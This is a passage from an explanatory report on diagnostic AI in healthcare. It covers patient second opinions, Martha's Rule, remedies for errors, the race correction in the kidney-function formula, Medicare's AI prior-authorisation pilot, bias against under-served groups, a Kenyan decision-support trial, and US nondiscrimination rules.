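Ploug and Holm accept that second opinions would add to clinicians' work, and they leave open exactly when a health service or insurer should pay for them. The added work depends mainly on how many patients ask. Suppose software helps to read 100,000 X-rays a year at one hospital and a second reading takes five minutes. If 1% of patients ask, the second readings take 83 hours, or about two weeks of one radiologist's time. If 10% ask, they take 833 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. A hospital could manage 83 hours, but 833 might delay other patients' results. The hospital could then limit second readings to serious diseases or to patients whose symptoms persist.

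Ploug and Holm suggest that another AI system could give the second opinion when no specialist is available. It could also do so within seconds, whereas patients can currently get second opinions only when treatment isn't urgent. Ploug and Holm stress that the second system must be substantially independent of the first, but leave what this requires to future research.

When a patient seeks a second opinion from another AI system, that system's independence from the first matters more than its accuracy. If 1,000 people with an all-clear ask for a second opinion, five of them might have a cancer the first system missed. A second system that finds 90% of cancers overall would find four or five of these if its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's. But both systems may struggle with the same faint tumours, especially if their developers trained them on similar images. The second system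 might then find only two of the five. If its specificity is 90%, it would also flag about 100 healthy people.

A radiologist could settle these disagreements by reading the 100 or so flagged images instead of all 1,000. The time saved makes a second AI a useful filter where radiologists are scarce, but the radiologist would never see the cancers that both systems missed. A patient with a specific reason for doubt should still be able to reach a person, who should read the image before seeing either system's result.

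### Martha's Rule

England already has a model for reviews that patients can start themselves, though its designers didn't have AI in mind. It was introduced after Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, at age 13, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Her parents had told hospital staff they were worried. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care sooner.

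The health service began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024 and extended it to all acute hospitals in England the following year. It is a safety programme, not a statute. Staff must ask patients every day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a separate critical care team for an urgent review at any hour, and patients and their families can do the same by calling a number the hospital advertises.

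NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025. About one in 20 (241) led to a potentially life-saving intervention, such as a move to intensive care. Some of those patients would presumably have got the same care a little later without a call. The 143 hospitals in the first phase averaged less than one call a week each, so patients don't seem to have overwhelmed the service.

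The rule avoids several obstacles the man faces. If a sepsis alert doesn't go off while a patient gets worse, her family can call without knowing that the alert exists, getting an explanation of it or showing that anyone made a mistake. The reviewers come from a different team and arrive while there is still time to act.

It wouldn't have helped him, because he went home after his X-ray and his cancer grew too slowly to look like an emergency. A version for diagnostic results would need a phone number on the result letter and a radiologist who could look again within days.

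### Correcting the record, complaining and claiming compensation

The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. This works well for plain facts, such as whether someone smokes. The hospital must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But correcting the data doesn't by itself change a score that software has already calculated from it, so the patient should also ask the hospital to run the software again.

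The man's report is harder to correct. The word "clear" is wrong about his lungs but accurately records what the radiologist concluded, and he needs the original wording as evidence. He should ask for a dated note beside it, saying that a later review found a visible shadow. Without the note, another doctor might take the old report as evidence that the tumour was not there in March 2025.

If the patient complains to the hospital, it may apologise but keep its threshold at 0.40. He can go to a data protection authority if the hospital withholds his data, but the authority won't decide whether the radiologist was careless. *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) explains that every EU country recognises some right to an effective remedy, but that patients' rights are scattered across national, European and international rules. It proposes a single EU charter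 that would update these rights and add new ones, including a right to meaningful human contact. AI may also make complaints easier to write. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that American patients can use it to appeal against an insurer's refusal.

To get compensation, he would probably have to show that the hospital or radiologist was careless, because his hospital installed the software too early for the EU's new Product Liability Directive to apply. He would also have to show that the delay harmed him, and a claim can fail on this point even when the mistake is obvious. In *Gregg v Scott* (House of Lords, 2005), a doctor wrongly told an English patient that a lump was harmless. The error delayed his cancer treatment by nine months and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have survived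 ten years even with prompt treatment. French courts, by contrast, can award part of the damages for a lost chance.

### Correcting a result for a whole group

All these remedies depend on the patient suspecting an error and having the energy to pursue it. American transplant hospitals corrected a diagnostic error for thousands of people without waiting for them to complain, although the error came from an ordinary formula rather than AI.

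Laboratories estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The standard American formulas also used age, sex and race. In the studies used to develop them, Black participants had better kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level, so the formulas multiplied a Black patient's result by about 1.16 or 1.21, depending on the formula.

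A patient in the US can start to build up waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor once the estimate falls to 20, or on starting dialysis. With a multiplier of 1.16, a Black patient reached 20 only when the rest of the formula gave

$$\frac{20}{1.16} \approx 17.2.$$

If her kidney function was falling by two points a year, she qualified about 17 months later than a patient of another race with the same blood test, age and sex. Waiting time strongly affects who gets the next kidney, so she stayed behind that patient on the list.

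In 2022, the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function to list patients for transplant. In January 2023, it gave each hospital a year to inform everyone on its kidney list, search for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula, and apply to have their waiting time backdated. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time. One woman in Philadelphia learned from a letter that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019.

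Several things made this possible. The error came from one known term, so anyone could recalculate a result without it. Hospitals could look up old blood tests, and the network had a list of the people waiting and authority over every transplant hospital. Lost waiting time can also be restored, unlike eleven months of missed cancer treatment.

The correction did not help patients who had already died or whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant. Patients without old blood tests had trouble proving an earlier date. Backdating also moved other patients down the list, though it did so by removing an advantage the formula had given them.

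A learned model rarely has a single term that someone can delete. But if hospitals have kept the images and scores, a developer that fixes a faulty model could run the new version on those images and send the hospitals a list of the patients whose results change. The hospitals could then contact those patients, as the transplant hospitals did.

### Review before a refusal takes effect

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, private companies have used AI since January 2026 to assess prior authorisation requests for certain procedures in six states. The pilot concerns payment rather than diagnosis, but Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a clinician must review every refusal. Patients therefore don't have to ask for this check.

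In Texas, physicians reviewing requests that hadn't passed at first approved more than half of them. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes the underlying figures to a Washington Post report on Cohere Health, the company that handles requests there. These weren't necessarily all wrong refusals, since the software may have passed some of the requests to a physician without refusing them.

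The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the government and obtained records that show how such a review can go wrong. According to the first batch, which EFF released in September 2026, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days, against a target of 72 hours. The companies earn money from refusals unless the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores cut their pay by only 5% to 10%.

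*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second batch of records, totaling more than 800 pages. Hanson reports that the records include warning letters from Medicare to four of the six companies, one of which had sent out blank or incomplete decision letters. A patient can hardly appeal a refusal that gives no reasons. Hanson adds that the warning letters don't establish whether anyone lost necessary care.

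A hospital couldn't easily copy this arrangement for missed diagnoses. Medicare's reviewers need to check only the requests the software doesn't approve, but to catch missed cancers the same way, doctors would have to review every negative result.

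## How deployment can move harm onto under-served patients

Deploying a diagnostic system can reduce errors overall but increase them within some groups of patients, which shifts harm onto those groups. The groups most at risk are under-served populations, which have poorer access to care or appear too rarely in the data used to build and test the system.

Suppose 11,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, 9,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Human readers find 84% of the cases in each group. The hospital replaces them with an AI system that finds 90% in A and 75% in B.

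| | Missed by human readers | Missed by the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,440 | 900 | −540 |
| Group B | 320 | 500 | +180 |
| Total | 1,760 | 1,400 | −360 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 84% to 87.3%, so a hospital that checks only this figure will see an improvement. Group B has 18% of the ill patients, but its share of the misses has risen from 18% to 36%. Because the group is small, its losses barely affect the total. Total misses would still fall even if the AI found only 58% of B's cases.

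If the AI instead found 86% of the cases in B, the gap between the groups would grow from zero to four points, but B would have 40 fewer misses than before, so harm would not have shifted onto B. The wider gap may still be unfair, but switching the system off would make both groups worse off.

A hospital could use the AI for group A and keep human readers for group B, which would cut total misses to 1,220 and avoid the 180 extra misses in B. The original deployment leaves 360 fewer people undiagnosed, which would be a strong argument for it if the only alternative were to use no AI. But compared with using the AI for A alone, the hospital's only gain from using it for B as well is the money it saves on readers.

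### Why errors differ between groups

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose a model is trained on 9,500 images from group A and 500 from group B. An adjustment that prevents errors on 1% of A's images (95) and causes errors on 10% of B's (50) reduces the total, so training will favour it. Whole countries can be in group B's position. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues point out in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that language models learn mostly from data produced by high-income health systems, and so may be less suited to the diseases, record-keeping and resources of poorer countries.

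A model can learn past under-treatment from its labels. Suppose doctors diagnosed only 80 of 100 ill patients in group B and recorded the other 20 as healthy. A model that reproduced those records perfectly would miss the same 20 patients, yet its sensitivity measured against the records would be 100%.

The best-known example is a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that the program predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

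A single threshold can also produce unequal errors across groups, even if the model ranks patients well within each group. If a disease is rarer in one group, or its signs are fainter, ill patients in that group tend to get lower scores. More of them then fall below the threshold that the hospital chose for all its patients.

Chest X-ray models seem to show this effect. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often models labelled someone with a disease as healthy, using three large datasets and a combined one. This happened more often to patients in under-served groups, and more often still to those in two such groups, such as Hispanic women.

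The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in March 2025, examined a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports. In the largest dataset, the underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms. This pattern suggests that part of the gap comes from where the threshold falls, because a model that was just worse at reading one group's images would probably make more errors of both kinds.

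Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the 2021 study tested its models on data that may share the biases of the training data. If the labels were less accurate for Black patients, for example, some of the apparent misses could be errors in the labels. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it doesn't show that the models are fair, since biased labels can hide missed disease as well as exaggerate it.

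### Unreadable images and missing care

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy had performed well in laboratory tests before clinics in Thailand began using it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied 11 of these clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was supposed to answer within minutes.

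The eye-screening system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months as too low in quality. Few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken, which helps the pupils widen enough for a good photograph. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. Under the study's rules, patients with rejected images were referred to a specialist at another facility, so some faced a day of travel and lost wages. Because of this, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

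An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images would not include cases missed because of those rejections. Suppose software has 90% sensitivity on readable images at every clinic, but rejects 5% of images at a well-equipped clinic and 25% at a poor one. If patients with rejected images never reach a specialist, the first clinic finds about 86% of cases and the second about 68%.

The researchers in Thailand responded by changing the rules so that a specialist would review rejected images alongside the patient's record before deciding on a referral. That saved some patients the journey without altering the software. A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and published in 2022, found that the software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists reading the same images. So the early difficulties do not mean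 the software was a poor choice for Thailand.

Even a correct result helps only if the patient can get treatment. The share of ill patients who benefit from screening is roughly

$$\text{share tested} \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share who reach care after a positive result}.$$

A diagnostic system might have a sensitivity of 90% for every group. If 90% of the ill patients in one group are tested and 90% of those with positive results reach care, 73% of the group's ill patients benefit. If only 60% are tested in a second group and half of those with positive results reach care, 27% benefit. The developer could truthfully report equal accuracy for both groups. More accurate software would do little for the second group, which needs clinics, transport and specialists.

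### Errors that are harder to correct for some patients

Clinicians may also catch the AI's errors less often in one group than in another. In the opening example, suppose they catch half of the AI's misses in group A but only a fifth of those in group B. The misses fall to 450 in A and 400 in B, and B's share rises from 36% to 47%.

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested how doctors use AI advice for patients with different skin tones. The researchers showed 364 images of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. Without AI advice, dermatologists diagnosed 38% of the images correctly and primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin than on light skin.

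AI advice made dermatologists and primary-care doctors each at least a third more accurate. But it widened primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by about five percentage points, while dermatologists' gap did not clearly change. The AI was about equally accurate on both skin tones, so the wider gap must have come from how primary-care doctors used its suggestions. They may have found it harder to tell which suggestions fitted an image of dark skin. They still became more accurate on both skin tones, so the AI widened a gap without shifting harm onto patients with dark skin. Testing the software alone can therefore miss an inequality that appears once doctors use it.

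A smaller trial found no such effect. Goh, Bunning and colleagues, in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about the case, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

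The results are compatible. Skin colour changes how a rash looks, so advice about it may be harder to judge, whereas the facts of a chest-pain case can be the same for two patients of different races. The chest-pain trial mainly tested whether doctors would apply similar advice unequally, and they didn't. The trial included only 50 physicians and one scenario, so it can't rule out a modest difference and provides little evidence about other diseases.

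Radiologists also can't see some of the information that a model may use. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes research in which models could identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images, even when the images were too degraded for experts to recognise as medical images. If a model treats Black patients' scans differently, a radiologist can't tell from looking at one scan.

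Some patients who might notice an error are less likely than others to be believed. Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, apply two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads listeners to give someone's word too little credit, as when a doctor dismisses a woman's report that her pain is getting worse. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people lack the concepts to make sense of their experience. For example, a patient cannot suspect that software misread her X-ray if she has never heard that software can read one.

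Brown and Yamoah make a similar point about sub-Saharan Africa, where people in cities or with more digital experience may guess that software assessed them, while others do not realize it. In Ghana, some patients may rely mainly on a symptom-checking chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor. If it wrongly reassures them, no clinician sees them to correct the mistake.

Unequal complaint rates also distort which errors the developer fixes. Suppose one in ten of the 450 patients still missed in group A complains, but only one in 50 of the 400 in group B. The developer receives 45 complaints from A and eight from B. If it decides what to fix by counting complaints, it will work mainly on A's errors, although a patient in B is four times as likely to be missed.

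### Evidence that AI widens access

So far, human readers have seen all of group B's patients and found 84% of its cases, but many under-served patients have no such reader. If only half of B's patients reached one, human readers would find 840 of the 2,000 cases and 1,160 people would go undiagnosed. An AI that tested everyone and found 75% of cases would miss 500, so the software that harmed B in the first example would now help it by finding 660 more cases than human readers would.

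Some of the best evidence for this comes from eye screening for people with diabetes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young people aged 8 to 21. Everyone in one group had an autonomous AI eye exam during a diabetes appointment. The others were referred to an eye specialist, and only 22% of them completed an exam within six months.

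The completion rate was 100% partly because the design tested patients who were already in the room. Follow-up was less complete. The AI found a possible problem in 25 young people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist. That is much better than 22%, but the other nine did not get the examination they needed.

Patients who were served worst before deployment can gain the most from it. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) compared clinics in the Johns Hopkins health system that adopted autonomous AI eye screening with clinics that did not. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Black patients who had their annual eye exam rose by 12.2 percentage points at the clinics with AI and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The clinics weren't randomised, so other differences between them may explain some of this. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that sells the system, co-authored the study.

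Comparisons with human care should also allow for doctors' own unequal accuracy, which has received little study. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched 3,724 articles for *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* and found only 16 studies suitable for comparing how accurately doctors or medical students diagnose disease on darker and lighter skin.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. Getting people to a clinic is only part of the problem, because 60% of the deaths that healthcare could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system.

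Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check clinical officers' work. Penda's earlier software used fixed decision trees, which worked poorly for the variety of patients its staff see, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's identity, to a language model while the officer types. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice. Penda did not reward officers for following it or penalize them for ignoring it.

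The tool can catch serious omissions. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her find a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

In an early study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI, which supplied the model and worked with Penda on the study. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients did better. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

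Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The tool's effect probably lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a small benefit.

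Expert reviewers rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. It cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The tool used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, so a newer model might do better.

Officers often used their power to reject the advice in red warnings, in whole or in part. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Of the 1,000, officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 289 of these must have been partial acceptances, even if every rejection and every full acceptance was unjustified.

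The officers were free to override the advice, but the reviewers thought they often used that freedom badly. This may help explain why good advice had so little effect on patients. However, the reviewers judged from records, and an officer may have known something that wasn't in them, such as that the patient could not afford a test. Forcing officers to follow the advice would also have imposed it in the 42 cases where reviewers rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

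All the clinics belonged to one private urban network with regular audits. A rural public clinic might benefit more because its care has more room to improve, or less because it lacks the medicines and specialists needed to follow the advice.

### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the federal health department (HHS) applied it to software through a regulation known as 45 CFR 92.210. The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to an AI model, and it places the duties on the hospital that uses the tool. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) gives three requirements:

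- The hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains what counts as reasonable. The office looks at a hospital's size and resources, what it could have known about the tool, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department must do more than a small practice.

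A hospital can identify risks by reading published studies or asking vendors which inputs their tools use, though some vendors may disclose less once the HTI-5 rule ends their duty to do so. The hospital can reduce risks by auditing a tool in use, telling patients about the tool, or having staff override and report decisions that may be discriminatory. One of the office's examples is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen and can read falsely high for patients with darker skin. A hospital could train staff to check these patients for other signs of breathing trouble before sending them home.

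The duties to identify and reduce risks cover only tools that use a listed characteristic as an input. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, point out that many biased tools don't use any. A chest X-ray model, for example, may take only the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to it, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for bias. The rule may also push hospitals towards tools that leave out race or sex, even when a tool that used them would make fewer errors for under-served patients.

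La Cava and colleagues also doubt the government's estimate that a hospital can review all its tools for discrimination in one hour. Experts took ten months to review a single kidney formula with two variables.

The rule remains in force. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but not 92.210, and a Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions still apply. It is less certain how actively the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which made the department's intentions harder to judge.

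Since then, the civil rights office has worked on university admissions, religious objections and parents' access to children's records, according to *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks* (Medina and Azim, 2026), which mentions no action over diagnostic software. The office still uses Section 1557. In September 2026 it announced that Duke University's medical school had violated the law in its admissions (HHS Office for Civil Rights, *HHS OCR Releases Findings of Civil Rights Investigation into Duke School*, 2026).

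A change to the regulations under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme with federal funding. Until July 2026, HHS regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group. HHS has now ended that liability and will treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. Most AI cases would be about disparate impact, because a hospital that buys a model that misses more disease in Black patients almost never intends that result.

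LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI and other older laws for its enforcement, so a hospital accused over a biased model might argue that the change protects it too. Patients can also sue under Section 1557 themselves. La Cava and colleagues are unsure whether many will, or whether such suits could make up for weak government enforcement.

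### What the remedies cost

The opening example shows how many ill patients each choice would miss. It assumes again that human readers are available to everyone.

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers for everyone | 1,440 | 320 | 1,760 |
| AI for everyone | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| AI for A, human readers for B | 900 | 320 | 1,220 |
| AI with a lower threshold for B, finding 84% | 900 | 320 | 1,220 |
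| AI retrained to find 90% in B | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |

Without results reported by group, nobody would know that the second row contains a problem, although reporting them doesn't directly prevent errors. Such reporting requires many confirmed diagnoses. A hospital needs about 145 ill patients from group B to have an 80% chance of detecting that sensitivity in that group is 75% and not 84%. If 1% of people have the disease, the hospital must screen roughly 14,500 people in B and find out which of them were ill.

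Dividing patients into smaller groups soon leaves many groups too small to check. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital by sex, race, age and language. Only about 20% of the resulting groups were large enough to detect even a difference between outcome rates of 40% and 50%. A hospital should therefore choose in advance a few groups where it has a medical reason to expect problems, and pool data with other hospitals to check the rest.

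Clinics with poor records need another way to establish the correct diagnosis. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics by having physicians examine the same patients and by running laboratory tests for common conditions. This gives far better evidence than old notes, but it requires physicians, whom such clinics lack.

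A lower threshold for group B could be quick to introduce, but it would raise more false alarms. Suppose B has 200,000 people, 2,000 of them ill, and the new threshold finds 180 more cases but cuts specificity from 90% to 80%. The programme would then raise 19,800 more false alarms, or 110 for each extra case found. People in group B should have a say in whether that is worthwhile, because they would receive both the extra diagnoses and the extra false alarms.

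No choice of thresholds can make every measure equal. Writing $p$ for the share of a group that is ill, $s$ for sensitivity and $v$ for positive predictive value,

$$\text{false positive rate} = s \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v}.$$

If a model detects 80% of ill patients in two groups, and 80% of its positive results are correct in both, its false positive rate is 5% in a group where 20% are ill and 20% in a group where half are ill. Healthy people in the second group are therefore four times as likely to get a false positive, even though a positive result is equally reliable in both. La Cava and colleagues conclude that developers and clinicians must decide which type of error does more harm and equalise its rate across groups first.

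Thresholds based on race carry other risks. The formula that delayed Black patients' kidney transplants adjusted for race. An American hospital that set thresholds by race might also be accused of intentional discrimination, especially since HHS has removed a provision that let funded programmes give race special consideration to reach groups they served poorly. Setting thresholds by hospital or type of scanner avoids sorting patients by race. This works well if scores differ because of local equipment or the local mix of patients, but it won't help much if the groups attend the same hospital and use the same scanner.

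Improving the data could give the lowest total in the table, but it takes the longest. Collecting more images from group B is not enough if their labels repeat old mistakes, so developers may have to pay for follow-up tests on patients whom doctors had considered healthy. Those patients give up time and privacy for a system that may mainly help others. Retraining can also change results for group A, so developers have to test both groups again.

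Delaying the AI for everyone prevents 180 extra misses in group B but causes 540 in group A. Delaying it only for group B avoids the extra misses in group A, and England's rule that a clinician must review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin follows the same logic. The hospital must then keep paying readers, and group B's patients may wait longer for their results than group A's. But in the version of the example where only half of group B's patients can reach a reader, the same delay would leave 660 more of them undiagnosed.
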